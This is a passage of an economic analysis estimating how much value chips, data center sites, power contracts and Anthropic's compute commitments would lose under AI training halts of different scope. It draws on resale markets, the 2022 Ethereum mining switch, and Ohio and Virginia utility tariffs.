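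Mihir Kshirsagar makes a stronger objection in *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argues that the second-hand market can support chips for five or six years only if it meets three conditions. First, there must be enough buyers, but Nvidia's data center business was already selling more than $115 billion a year, and the firms that buy older chips are a fraction of that size. Second, new chips must not arrive faster than those firms can absorb the old ones, but Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year. Third, rents should show healthy demand, but hourly H100 rents had fallen 70 percent.

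The third condition looks different a year later. Kshirsagar wrote that rents had fallen to operating cost plus a small margin, but the price he cites, $2.10 an hour in December 2025, was many times the cost of electricity, and contract rents then rose by more than a third. He also relies on an estimate that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient as the H100. The benchmarks Barkr cites show much smaller gains per chip, about 2 times in training and up to 3.4 times over an H200 in inference.

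The first two conditions are harder to dismiss, because they can't be tested during a shortage. Princeton CITP also points out that a buyer of used H100s needs power, cooling and engineers, so the firms able to buy them are largely the ones that would be selling. This did no harm in 2026, because almost nobody wanted to sell, but it would be the main problem if these firms all wanted to sell at once.

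### Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026

A company that stops training can also use the chips to serve its own customers, and Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what that would earn. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of that, $2.38 billion, or 27 percent, went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most $640 million went to free users and at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, to training, research and internal use. Revenue was $16.29 billion.

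If a dollar of computing buys the same serving capacity whichever use it is moved from, moving all of it to paying customers would multiply their capacity by about 3.8. Moving all but the computing that serves free users would multiply it by 3.5. Both figures are somewhat too high, because Anthropic's staff use Claude for their own work and would presumably continue to.

Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It also says that it buys extra capacity at short notice when it runs out, usually at a higher price, which is good evidence that more capacity would be worth at least what it costs. Very little of it would have to sell at current prices. Revenue was almost seven times the cost of serving, so 36 percent more sales would bring in another $5.9 billion, as much as the entire research budget for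 computing, and would use only 15 percent of the research chips. (Fees to cloud partners and marketing take another 19 cents of each dollar of revenue.)

Selling the rest would probably require lower prices, and what that earns depends on how strongly customers respond. Suppose that each 1 percent cut in price raises usage by about e percent. Then multiplying paid capacity by 3.5 changes revenue to:

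new revenue = 16.29 × 3.5^(1 − 1/e)

| e | Price needed to sell all the capacity, as a share of today's | Half-year revenue | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29% | $16.3 billion | 0 |
| 1.2 | 35% | $20.1 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 1.5 | 43% | $24.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| 2.0 | 53% | $30.4 billion | $14.1 billion |

At an e of about 1.3, the extra revenue would match what the research chips cost. If e is below 1, Anthropic would do better to leave some of those chips idle. The table is pessimistic because it ignores customers Anthropic is turning away at today's prices.

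Nobody has published a good estimate of e, the price elasticity of demand, for AI models. SemiAnalysis calls the demand "relatively inelastic (for now)", meaning that users would keep buying if prices rose, because the tools are worth far more to them than they cost. It takes this as a reason to expect higher rents. But inelastic demand also means that if a halt suddenly tripled the supply, prices would have to fall a long way before users took all of it.

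The shortage may also end as Anthropic's orders arrive. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, while its revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. If all that capacity went to serving customers and revenue stayed where it was, each dollar spent on computing would bring in 45 cents of revenue. Revenue has been growing quickly (it was 14 times higher than in the first half of 2025), so the figure would probably be higher. Still, Anthropic may not have enough paying users to fill the chips it has ordered, even though it can easily fill its current ones.

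These estimates also assume that customers stay, which is less likely if Anthropic stops alone. If every developer stopped, they would all move their chips to inference at the same time.

### When the natural buyers stop together

*Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) explains why specialized assets can sell for much less than they are worth in their best use. The buyer who can get the most out of an airliner or an oil rig is usually another company in the same industry. But whatever forced the owner to sell has often hurt its competitors too, so they can't raise the money to buy. The asset then goes to an outsider, who has no experience of running it and bids low to allow for mistakes. The price can stay low until the industry recovers.

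A halt on all frontier training would lower chip prices for two reasons. First, developers would need fewer chips, so each chip would be worth less, even to a buyer with plenty of money. Second, some owners would need cash quickly, and the companies best able to use their chips would also be short of money. Only the second effect is a fire sale in Shleifer and Vishny's sense, and it affects owners who have to sell, such as a neocloud (a newer firm that mainly rents out accelerators) whose lenders want their money back. A cloud company with large profits elsewhere can keep its chips and wait, though it would lose more by waiting than an airliner's owner would, because chips go out of date much faster.

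The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives argues that prices would collapse only if the large buyers of computing ran out of uses for it or already had enough capacity, which it considered unlikely in mid-2026. A halt on all frontier training would make that happen much sooner, because all of these buyers would lose one of their main uses for computing on the same day.

The resale studies discussed earlier differ in how many companies were in trouble. The aerospace plants that Ramey and Shapiro studied closed while their whole industry was shrinking, so they are the closest match to an industry-wide halt, although machine tools stay usable much longer than GPUs stay in demand. Other aerospace companies still bought a disproportionate share of the equipment, and selling it took years. Kermani and Ma's liquidation estimates mostly concern one bankrupt company at a time, so they are better evidence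 for a halt at a single company. Of the industries they cover, transportation has the equipment most like accelerators, and its recoveries are high.

### Ethereum stops paying for GPUs

GPUs have lost a major use overnight once before. Until September 2022, people used GPUs to earn ether, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, by competing to solve arithmetic puzzles. Ethereum paid these miners about 13,000 ether a day, worth around $20 million at the time. On 15 September it switched to a system without the puzzles, and the payments to miners stopped.

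Within hours, many miners switched their GPUs to other cryptocurrencies with similar puzzles, but these could support only a few percent of the earlier mining. The largest, Ethereum Classic, paid out less than $1 million a day. A cryptocurrency pays a fixed number of coins however many GPUs compete for them, so each new arrival reduced everyone's share, and many miners were soon earning less than they spent on electricity.

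Used graphics cards kept some value after Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, because gamers wanted them. Prices had already fallen by roughly half since the start of the year, as cryptocurrencies crashed and shops filled up with unsold cards. The switch had been planned for years, so much of its effect on prices probably came before it happened and can't be separated cleanly from the other causes. Prices kept drifting down afterward but did not collapse suddenly.

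There is no reliable count of how many mining GPUs were put to other uses. Some mining companies, including Hive and Hut 8, moved part of their fleets to cloud computing. Mining rigs were badly suited to it because they often connected each GPU to a cheap computer through a very slow link, which was enough for mining but little else. CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, started as an Ethereum miner. It began moving into cloud computing well before Ethereum stopped using miners, and it built its AI business mostly on new data center chips.

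Inference would have to absorb AI chips the way gamers absorbed used mining cards. It is a much better alternative use than mining other cryptocurrencies was, because lower prices can attract more inference, while the number of coins to be mined was fixed. But if a halt also stopped developers from running their most capable models, no comparable group of buyers would remain. Data center GPUs are poor graphics cards, and advertising systems, smaller models and scientific computing are all far smaller markets than frontier AI.

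### A rough value for each scope of halt

The table gives A for an H100 or similar GPU that stays in a working data center, as a percentage of the rent it earned before the halt. Only the second row is based on market prices; the other ranges are the author's judgment. An owner who had to sell quickly would get less in every row.

| Scope of the halt | A, as a share of rent before the halt | Basis |
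|---|---|---|
| One training run | 95–100% | Judgment. The company gives the chips to its next job; Anthropic already treats its computing as one pool for all its work. |
| One company's line | 75–100% | Market prices. One-year rents were $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, and used H100 servers were on offer at 76 percent of the price of new ones. |
| All frontier training | 30–70% | Judgment. Anthropic's orders would earn 45 cents per dollar if all of them went to serving and revenue did not grow; aerospace equipment sold for 28 cents on the dollar. |
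| Most advanced AI | 5–25% | Judgment. Other cryptocurrencies could replace only a few percent of Ethereum's payments to miners, though AI chips have more alternatives than that. |

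## Data center buildings, grid connections and power contracts

A chip in a powered data center sells for more than the same chip in a warehouse, so in a halt an owner could lose some of the value of the building and its electricity supply as well as the chips. Both cost less than the chips and last much longer, but the owner can't move them and often has to keep paying for a grid connection after the site stops using it.

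### The cost and life of each part

The earlier figure of $44 billion per gigawatt counts only the power that reaches the servers. Cooling and other overheads typically bring a site's total power to about 1.3 times that, and Epoch AI puts the cost per gigawatt of total power closer to $30 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on Investing.com, gives a more detailed breakdown of the electrical and cooling equipment by the investment research firm Bernstein. The table combines the two sources, so the shares are approximate. The servers' lifespan comes from Epoch AI's cost model, and the other lifespans are engineering rules of thumb.

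| Part | Share of the cost of a site | Typical life |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 68% | 5–6 years |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | 20–30 years |
| Transformers | 5% | 30–40 years |
| Battery systems that bridge short power cuts | 4% | 10–15 years |
| Cooling | 4% | 15–20 years |
| Building shell, land, wiring and labor | about 13% | 30 years or more for the shell |

Epoch AI's model spreads each purchase over its life with the formula for a loan with equal yearly payments:

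yearly cost = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With a discount rate r of 8 to 11 percent, the yearly charges given earlier (24 cents per dollar of servers and 13 cents per dollar of building) imply a life n of five to six years for the servers and 12 to 18 years for the facility as a whole. Everything other than computing hardware makes up almost a third of the purchase price but, because it lasts longer, only about a fifth of the yearly capital cost.

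In a halt, the owner of a new site would worry most about the chips, but as the site ages, the building and its power would become the larger concern. After five years, the servers are near the end of their life, while a facility that lasts 15 years has ten left and retains around $9 billion of its original $14 billion if it loses value evenly.

A site with one gigawatt of servers uses about $590 million of electricity a year at the price and usage that Epoch AI assumes, which is 7 percent of its total yearly cost of $8.5 billion. Switching the site off would therefore save very little of what the owner has committed.

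### Buildings fitted to one generation of chips

A data center building can outlast two or three generations of chips, but its interior suits the generation it was designed for. A hall designed for 100 megawatts of servers in 100-kilowatt racks has room for about 1,000 racks. The same number of ordinary 10-kilowatt racks would fill the hall but use only a tenth of the available power. They would also need fans and air conditioning that the hall may not have.

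Newer chips cause the opposite problem, because a later rack that drew 300 kilowatts would leave plenty of floor space but overload the cables and coolant pipes that lead to each position. The operator would have to replace those, and perhaps the pumps, but could keep the shell, the substation and much of the outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch AI's model uses an estimate that liquid cooling adds only 7 to 10 percent to construction costs, or around $1 billion per gigawatt.

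Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella* that he "didn't want to get stuck with massive scale of one generation". Nvidia was releasing new chips faster than before, and he expected its Vera Rubin Ultra systems to have very different power per rack and cooling requirements from current ones. He preferred to build some capacity for each generation over several years.

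Nadella was explaining why Microsoft had slowed its expansion while its rivals sped up, so he had a reason to stress the risks of building quickly. He also gave other reasons for the slowdown, including not wanting to depend on a single AI company as a customer. Still, the technical problem is real, and Microsoft based large spending decisions on his view. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, who joined the interview, said his firm had cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about 9.5.

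A halt on frontier training would reduce this problem for many owners. They could keep running existing models on the racks the building was designed for, and would have less reason to buy new racks every year or two. The mismatch would be costly if a halt also stopped developers from running their most capable models, because owners might then have to find tenants who use ordinary servers.

Nadella added that the data-location rules described earlier can stop a site in Texas from serving European customers, even for work that isn't urgent.

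### Sites that changed tenants

The best-documented change of tenant is at Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe is building OpenAI's Stargate campus. Its eight buildings will supply about 1.2 gigawatts to Oracle and OpenAI. The two companies had also negotiated over an expansion of about 600 megawatts but dropped it in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* gives several reasons, including failed financing talks and winter weather that disrupted liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the real reason was that the expansion would not have power for about a year, by which time Nvidia would be selling its Rubin chips, the generation after the one planned for the site. Oracle and OpenAI had never finalized the lease, so they could withdraw.

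Later the same month, Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take over the project, according to *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WTOP News. Crusoe and Microsoft plan two more buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant next to OpenAI's campus. OpenAI said it had put the extra capacity in other locations.

The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*, citing a Bloomberg report, puts Microsoft's lease at about 700 megawatts and describes the facility as originally built for Oracle and OpenAI. But the AP story makes clear that the buildings had not yet gone up. Microsoft took over a plot, a plan for power and a developer already working next door, and it could still fit the design to its own chips. Abilene is therefore good evidence that a powered site can find a new tenant within weeks,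 but it does not show what refitting a finished building would cost.

Dylan Patel said that in the second half of 2024 Microsoft gave up a number of sites it had planned to lease, and that Google, Meta, Oracle and in some cases Amazon took them. Satya Nadella didn't dispute this and said Microsoft wanted to build in different places and at different times. Neither said what, if anything, Microsoft paid to withdraw, so the case is better evidence of demand for sites than of the cost of leaving one.

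Some sites have had trouble finding a tenant. In June 2026, Crusoe paused a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that it had been working on with the energy company Tallgrass. Crusoe said the client had asked for the pause, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian article that relays a Bloomberg report. According to the headline of Collins's *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (2026), however, the pause came because Crusoe had failed to win customers including Google. Either way, Crusoe had no one ready to use the site, even though computing was scarce that year and it had contracts for nearly 5 gigawatts elsewhere.

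Microsoft turned down an optional 700-megawatt later stage of a Texas campus offered by the neocloud Nscale, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). Its existing agreement with Nscale continues. An option like this moves the risk of a halted expansion from the AI company to the developer, who must decide how much land and power to secure before knowing whether the customer will want it.

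These changes all happened while other companies were still expanding. According to The Decoder, Nadella expects an oversupply of computing capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028, and looks forward to renting capacity cheaply. If every developer stopped training, sites still under construction would probably lose the most value. A finished site with chips in it can be used for inference, but few companies would pay to complete a half-built one while existing sites had spare capacity.

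### From bitcoin mines to AI data centers

Bitcoin miners have converted sites to AI, a more valuable use. A bitcoin mine is a cheap building full of chips that compute only one function, SHA-256. These chips can't run a neural network, so a miner who moves into AI has to sell them to other miners, move them to another mine or scrap them. The miner keeps the land, the substation and the grid connection, which take the longest to get.

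According to AP, developers first planned the Abilene site as a cryptocurrency mine, then expanded and redesigned it after ChatGPT set off the AI boom. Iris Energy, which started as a bitcoin miner, has agreed to rent computing capacity to Microsoft. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) describes new deals involving companies including the miner Hut 8 as evidence of how much access to power matters.

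A cryptocurrency mine can cool its machines with outside air and shut down when the power fails, but an AI data center needs liquid cooling, backup generators, batteries and a fast network. A new AI data center costs about $14 million per megawatt of server power, excluding computing hardware, based on Epoch AI's figures. Transformers account for roughly $2 million of that, using Bernstein's 5 percent estimate, and a miner has already paid for most of them. Converting a mine would therefore cost something like $12 million per megawatt, depending on how much of the shell the owner can keep and how much backup the customer wants.

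The conversion therefore saves only a small part of the construction cost. The miner's site is valuable mainly because it saves time. Epoch AI found that the large sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, and a new site may also have to wait for a grid connection.

These conversions from bitcoin mining to AI suggest that land and power keep their value when the equipment on a site becomes worthless. They are weaker evidence about what land and power would be worth in a halt, because the miners were switching to tenants who could pay far more than the miners earned from bitcoin. An AI site that had to go back to mining would need new chips and would have no use for most of its cooling and networking equipment. It would earn something from its grid connection, but probably much less than an AI tenant had paid.

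### Minimum charges and exit fees

A large electricity customer pays an energy charge for each kilowatt-hour it uses and a demand charge for the capacity the utility has to keep ready. The demand charge depends on the customer's highest use or on the capacity in its contract. A utility that builds lines and substations for a data center recovers the cost through demand charges over many years. If the data center closes, other customers may have to pay for the equipment.

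Utilities have responded with minimum charges. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025) ordered AEP Ohio to create a separate tariff for data centers. New data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less, according to Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). The Counsel, which represents residential customers, supported the settlement behind the tariff. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed it and proposed an alternative under which they would have paid less of the cost.

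The law firm Vorys notes that the previous minimum was 65 percent. A data center can phase in its use over up to four years and must then stay for at least eight. During the phase-in, it pays for 50 percent of its contracted load in the first year, 65 in the second, 80 in the third and 90 in the fourth, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*. (Vorys and Ohio Consumers' Counsel give 85 percent as the minimum, so the 90 percent may refer to something slightly different.)

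The fee for leaving early equals three years of minimum charges, and JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* says customers can use this option only after an initial period. Data Center Frontier says a customer can leave after eight years, either by giving three years' notice or by paying the fee to leave immediately.

Virginia has adopted similar rules. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) on the utility Dominion's rates created a class called GS-5, effective January 2027, for customers who need 25 megawatts or more. These customers will pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted distribution and transmission demand and 60 percent of their generation demand, according to Virginian Review's *SCC creates new class for large-scale energy users* (2025). Citizen Portal, which summarizes public meetings, reports that the contracts last 14 years and carry exit fees.

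Dominion's minimum covers power plants as well as wires because Dominion owns both. AEP Ohio only delivers electricity, and its customers buy the power itself from competing suppliers. A data center in Ohio that closes may therefore owe money under both its delivery and supply contracts.

Whoever signed the contract with the utility has to pay these charges. That may be the AI company, a cloud company or a developer like Crusoe. A developer would need a lease that passes the cost on to its tenant. Utilities protect themselves by asking for collateral, and AEP Ohio asks for more from data centers that lack an A-grade credit rating and enough cash. Utility Dive reports that a financial sponsor can put up the collateral if it also signs the contract. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) says that the security in such agreements has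 been large enough to cover the expected cost of energy over an initial term, often ten years.

Other customers may have to pay the 15 percent that Dominion's minimum charge leaves out. When a Virginia legislator asked about this, Pratt, who answered for the commission, acknowledged that it could happen in some cases, according to Citizen Portal.

An owner who finds a new tenant for the whole site avoids most of this loss, because the tenant can use the existing grid connection and its electricity use counts toward the contract's minimum. Transferring the contract would normally require the utility's consent, and the new customer would have to meet the same credit requirements. The owner usually can't transfer the capacity to another site, because the utility built the equipment for one location.

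### A 500-megawatt site that stops drawing power

Suppose a data center in Ohio has a 12-year contract for 500 megawatts and shuts down at the end of the sixth year. The tariff's actual rates depend on voltage and other charges, so this example assumes that delivery costs $10 per kilowatt of demand per month. The results are proportional to this figure.

Before the shutdown, the site pays for 500,000 kilowatts, or $60 million a year. Afterward it pays for 85 percent of that:

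500,000 kW × 85% × $10 × 12 months = $51 million a year

An owner that keeps the contract to the end pays $306 million over the remaining six years. If it can't leave before the end of year eight, it pays two years of minimum charges ($102 million) and an exit fee equal to three more years of charges ($153 million), or $255 million in total. Leaving early saves only one year of charges ($51 million) and gives up the connection. An owner that thinks it has a reasonable chance of finding a tenant would do better to keep paying.

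Dominion's terms cost more because the contract is longer and includes generation. If generation adds $10 per kilowatt per month, the site would pay $36 million a year for it, on top of the same $51 million for delivery.

| | AEP Ohio's terms | Dominion's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge after the shutdown | $51 million | $87 million |
| Years left on the contract | 6 | 8 |
| Total if the owner keeps the contract | $306 million | $696 million |
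| Share of a $15 billion site | 2% | 5% |

The $15 billion comes from Epoch AI's figure for a gigawatt of total power. Even if the assumed rates were twice as high, the charges would come to 4 percent of the cost of the site under AEP Ohio's terms and 9 percent under Dominion's. The charges are a serious expense for a small developer, but the owner could lose much more on the chips.

A data center that shut down would stop paying for energy, which would remove most of its power bill. Data centers use about 71 percent of their capacity on average, according to estimates in Epoch AI's model, so a 500-megawatt site would draw about 355 megawatts. At a total price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, its bill would be about $260 million a year. After a shutdown it would still owe the minimum charge under AEP Ohio's terms, which is about a fifth of that.

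The minimum charge drops out of V − A because the owner owes it either way, but it makes other uses of the site more attractive relative to leaving it empty. A new tenant adds little to the delivery charge, so a use that would be unprofitable if it had to cover the full charge may be worth taking on.

### Reselling power from purchase agreements and turbines

Many data center operators also sign power purchase agreements, in which they promise to buy the output of a power plant at a fixed price, often for 10 to 20 years. If the data center closes, the buyer still has to pay, but it can usually sell the electricity on the wholesale market. Assigning the agreement to another company generally requires the seller's consent. The yearly loss from reselling is:

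loss = Q × (K − M)

A buyer that resells electricity from a fixed-price contract gains or loses the difference between the market price and the contract price. For a site that uses about 3.1 million megawatt-hours a year, with a contract price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the buyer loses about $47 million a year if the market price is $45 and gains about $47 million if it is $75. An operator that signed when power was cheap could therefore make money by closing its data center and selling the electricity.

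Power has been scarce in PJM, the grid that covers the District of Columbia and 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM pays power plants to be available. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* reports that the price it pays rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day in 2024/25 to a cap of $325 in the auction for 2028/29. Even at the cap, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than it needed. If a power purchase agreement gives the buyer the right to sell a plant's availability, 500 megawatts would bring in $59 million a year at the later price, compared with $5 million at the earlier one.

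The resale value would fall if every developer stopped at once, as it would for chips. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). A halt that closed many data centers would remove much of the demand that made power expensive. A halt to training alone would have a smaller effect, because chips moved to inference would still draw power.

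Until regulators settle who bears the cost, households could also end up paying for power plants built for data centers that later close. To cover its shortage, PJM proposed to buy about 6.8 gigawatts of new supply under contracts of up to 15 years and to share the cost among all customers in each zone. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, largely because of doubts about who should pay. The Department of Energy argued that large users should.

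Some operators generate power on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The first phase of the Abilene campus has a 350-megawatt gas plant, which Oracle has described as a backup, and the plant planned for Microsoft's part would be more than twice as large. If the data center closes, the owner of the turbines bears the loss unless the tenant has agreed to keep paying. Turbines last for decades and other buyers can use them, so they should hold their resale value better than chips. However, removing a large turbine is expensive, and a contract for gas or pipeline space may continue after the turbine is removed.

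Selling the electricity to the grid may be a better option, but a connection that lets a data center draw power doesn't always let its owner send power back. A FERC official said in October 2026 that getting approval to connect a generator takes at least 375 days and can take two years or more, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026). Owners can shorten the wait by acquiring an existing power plant's connection rights. The owner of the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa plans to reopen it with rights from a solar plant, and FERC approved a similar transfer from a gas-and-oil plant to the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. These rights belong to power plants, so the two cases don't show that a data center could sell its right to draw power.

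### The connection queue and FERC's 2026 orders

A new data center has to wait in a queue while the utility or grid operator studies whether the network can supply it. A place in the queue can be valuable, but applying is cheap. AEP Ohio charges $10,000 to $100,000 for a study, according to JD Supra, and a site that opens a year earlier may earn far more than that. The low fee encourages developers to apply for several sites and build only some of them.

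A place in the grid connection queue is tied to a particular location, so an owner who wants to sell it usually has to sell the project as well. An owner who gives up a working connection during a halt may have to apply again afterward, which is another reason to keep paying the minimum charge for an empty site. The owner in the Ohio example would pay $51 million a year to be able to restart quickly, and utilities couldn't offer that capacity to anyone else in the meantime.

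In June 2026 FERC, which regulates electricity transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large users. FERC gave them 60 days to respond on five subjects, including faster studies, protection for other customers and service for users who can reduce their demand. Under the orders, data centers would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades their connections require, and states would keep control of retail rates, according to AP's *Federal Regulators Order Grid Operators to Speed Power* (2026). The tariffs in Ohio and Virginia therefore remain in force. The orders don't cover Abilene, because most of Texas has a separate grid.

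FERC's orders would make connections quicker to get but more expensive to abandon. Commissioner Chang doubted that individually negotiated agreements were enough to protect other customers and wanted a standard contract for recovering costs, according to Orrick. The grid operators' proposals include upfront deposits, proof that a project is ready and contracts to recover the cost of upgrades, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The details differ by region, and FERC had not yet approved the proposals in early December.

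PJM's first plan for managing large electricity users would have let it cut supply to those that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it interfered with the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed to study new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

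The Vanguard USA reports that the new process would apply to users of 50 megawatts or more and that PJM expects it to be twice as fast as the current one. PJM also wants to offer a service that it could interrupt when power is short. This could suit a training site better than an inference site, which answers users' questions, because training can save its progress and stop for a few hours. An owner who switched such a site to inference might need to apply for service that is less likely to be interrupted.

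PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days and expects to accept the first applications under the new process in late November 2027. If the reviews do take only a year, owners will have less reason to keep unused connections, since they could get new ones sooner after a halt.

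## Purchase commitments and debt

An AI company that halts a project can often find other uses for its computing capacity, but it may have to keep paying for more capacity than those uses need. Large developers rent most of their accelerators, often under contracts they sign years before the equipment arrives. Many are take-or-pay contracts, which charge the customer for an agreed amount of capacity even if it goes unused. The equipment's owner has usually borrowed to buy it and needs the payments to repay its lenders.

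A customer loses more in a halt if it can't cancel its purchase commitment. Suppose a company pays 10 a year for computing capacity that would earn 14 in the halted project and 6 in its next best use. If the company can cancel, it will, and it gives up the profit of 4 a year it would have made. If it can't, it will put the capacity to the next best use and lose 4 a year, which leaves it 8 a year worse off than without the halt.

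| | Customer can cancel | Customer can't cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's profit if the project continues | 14 − 10 = 4 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Customer's profit after a halt | 0 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Customer's cost of halting | 4 | 8 |
| Equipment owner's loss, if a new tenant pays 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Total loss | 8 | 8 |

The total for the equipment is V − A, and the contract only determines who pays it. Who pays still matters, because the customer decides whether to stop.

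Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes the same amount whether it trains a model, serves users or leaves the chips idle. After signing, any use that covers its own running costs is better than none, so the customer has a strong reason to keep the chips busy. The contract gives it almost no reason to prefer training or any other particular project.

### Anthropic's contracts

The most detailed public record of such contracts is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public and amended on 2 and 10 November. Except for the Google figure, the table uses Tom's Hardware's list of the contracts in the October version. The Google figure comes from the first amendment, which raised it from $114.5 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

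| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | $161.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery in 2028–2031 | Not stated; payments depend on the capacity made available |
| Google (cloud) | $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
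| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only if Nscale breaks the contract or misses its targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda can't lease a building in time |
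| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract, but there is no fixed dollar commitment |

Here, a supplier breaks the contract when it fails seriously and doesn't fix the failure. The cloud contracts set a minimum spend. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, a Reuters story, quotes the prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes the same provision in the Amazon contract.

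Apart from the SpaceX notice period, nearly all the exits in the table depend on the supplier failing to do something. The table lists no exit for a decision by Anthropic to stop training or for an order from a regulator. A contract may excuse a customer when the law prohibits it from meeting its obligations, but a ban on frontier training would not prohibit Anthropic from paying for capacity it could still use for inference.

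The Reuters story reported that about 80 percent of the $518 billion Anthropic then expected to spend was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. This matches the contracts it lists with Google ($111.1 billion at the time), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and Broadcom ($161.2 billion), which total $413.7 billion, or 80 percent. The rest was for SpaceX and AMD.

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic described $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments as conditional or terminable (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). That is 24 percent, a similar proportion of a larger total. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in the year to September 2027, less than two months of SpaceX's fee at full delivery. That figure therefore probably leaves out most of the SpaceX contracts, whose notice rights couldn't yet be used, so Anthropic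 could probably get out of more than 24 percent of its commitments within a year or so.

Anthropic doesn't control many of the conditions, though, such as whether a supplier can raise money, find a building or get a permit. If lenders became nervous during a halt, some suppliers would fail to meet these conditions and Anthropic would owe less. Lenders may already be nervous. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had nearly closed to companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out chips.

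Most of the money Anthropic has committed isn't due for years. The 10 November amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion, or 8 percent, is due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of the rest extends through 2045. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet, so a halt in late 2026 would leave Anthropic with few idle chips but large commitments to pay for chips arriving in 2027 and later. If the halt covered the whole industry, those chips would arrive when demand for them was lower.

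Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion under short-term commitments that cost significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. About half of its spending is therefore on capacity it could drop fairly quickly. Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open, which would make a later halt more expensive.

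### Why the published totals differ

News reports put Anthropic's commitments at between $450 billion and about $900 billion. The estimates differ mostly because they rely on documents from different dates and count different things. The table reconciles the $518 billion figure from September with the range that Tom's Hardware calculated from the October prospectus.

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Six suppliers in the confidential draft that Reuters saw | 518 |
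| Increases at Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | + 53 |
| Nscale and Lambda, which the Reuters figure left out | + 86 |
| TPU capacity for 2028–2031, estimated | + 125 to 150 |
| Deals named in the October prospectus | 782 to 807 |

The upper end matches the estimate of up to $807 billion from the financial news site MarketWatch. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that this figure mixes firm commitments with potential spending and isn't a total Anthropic disclosed.

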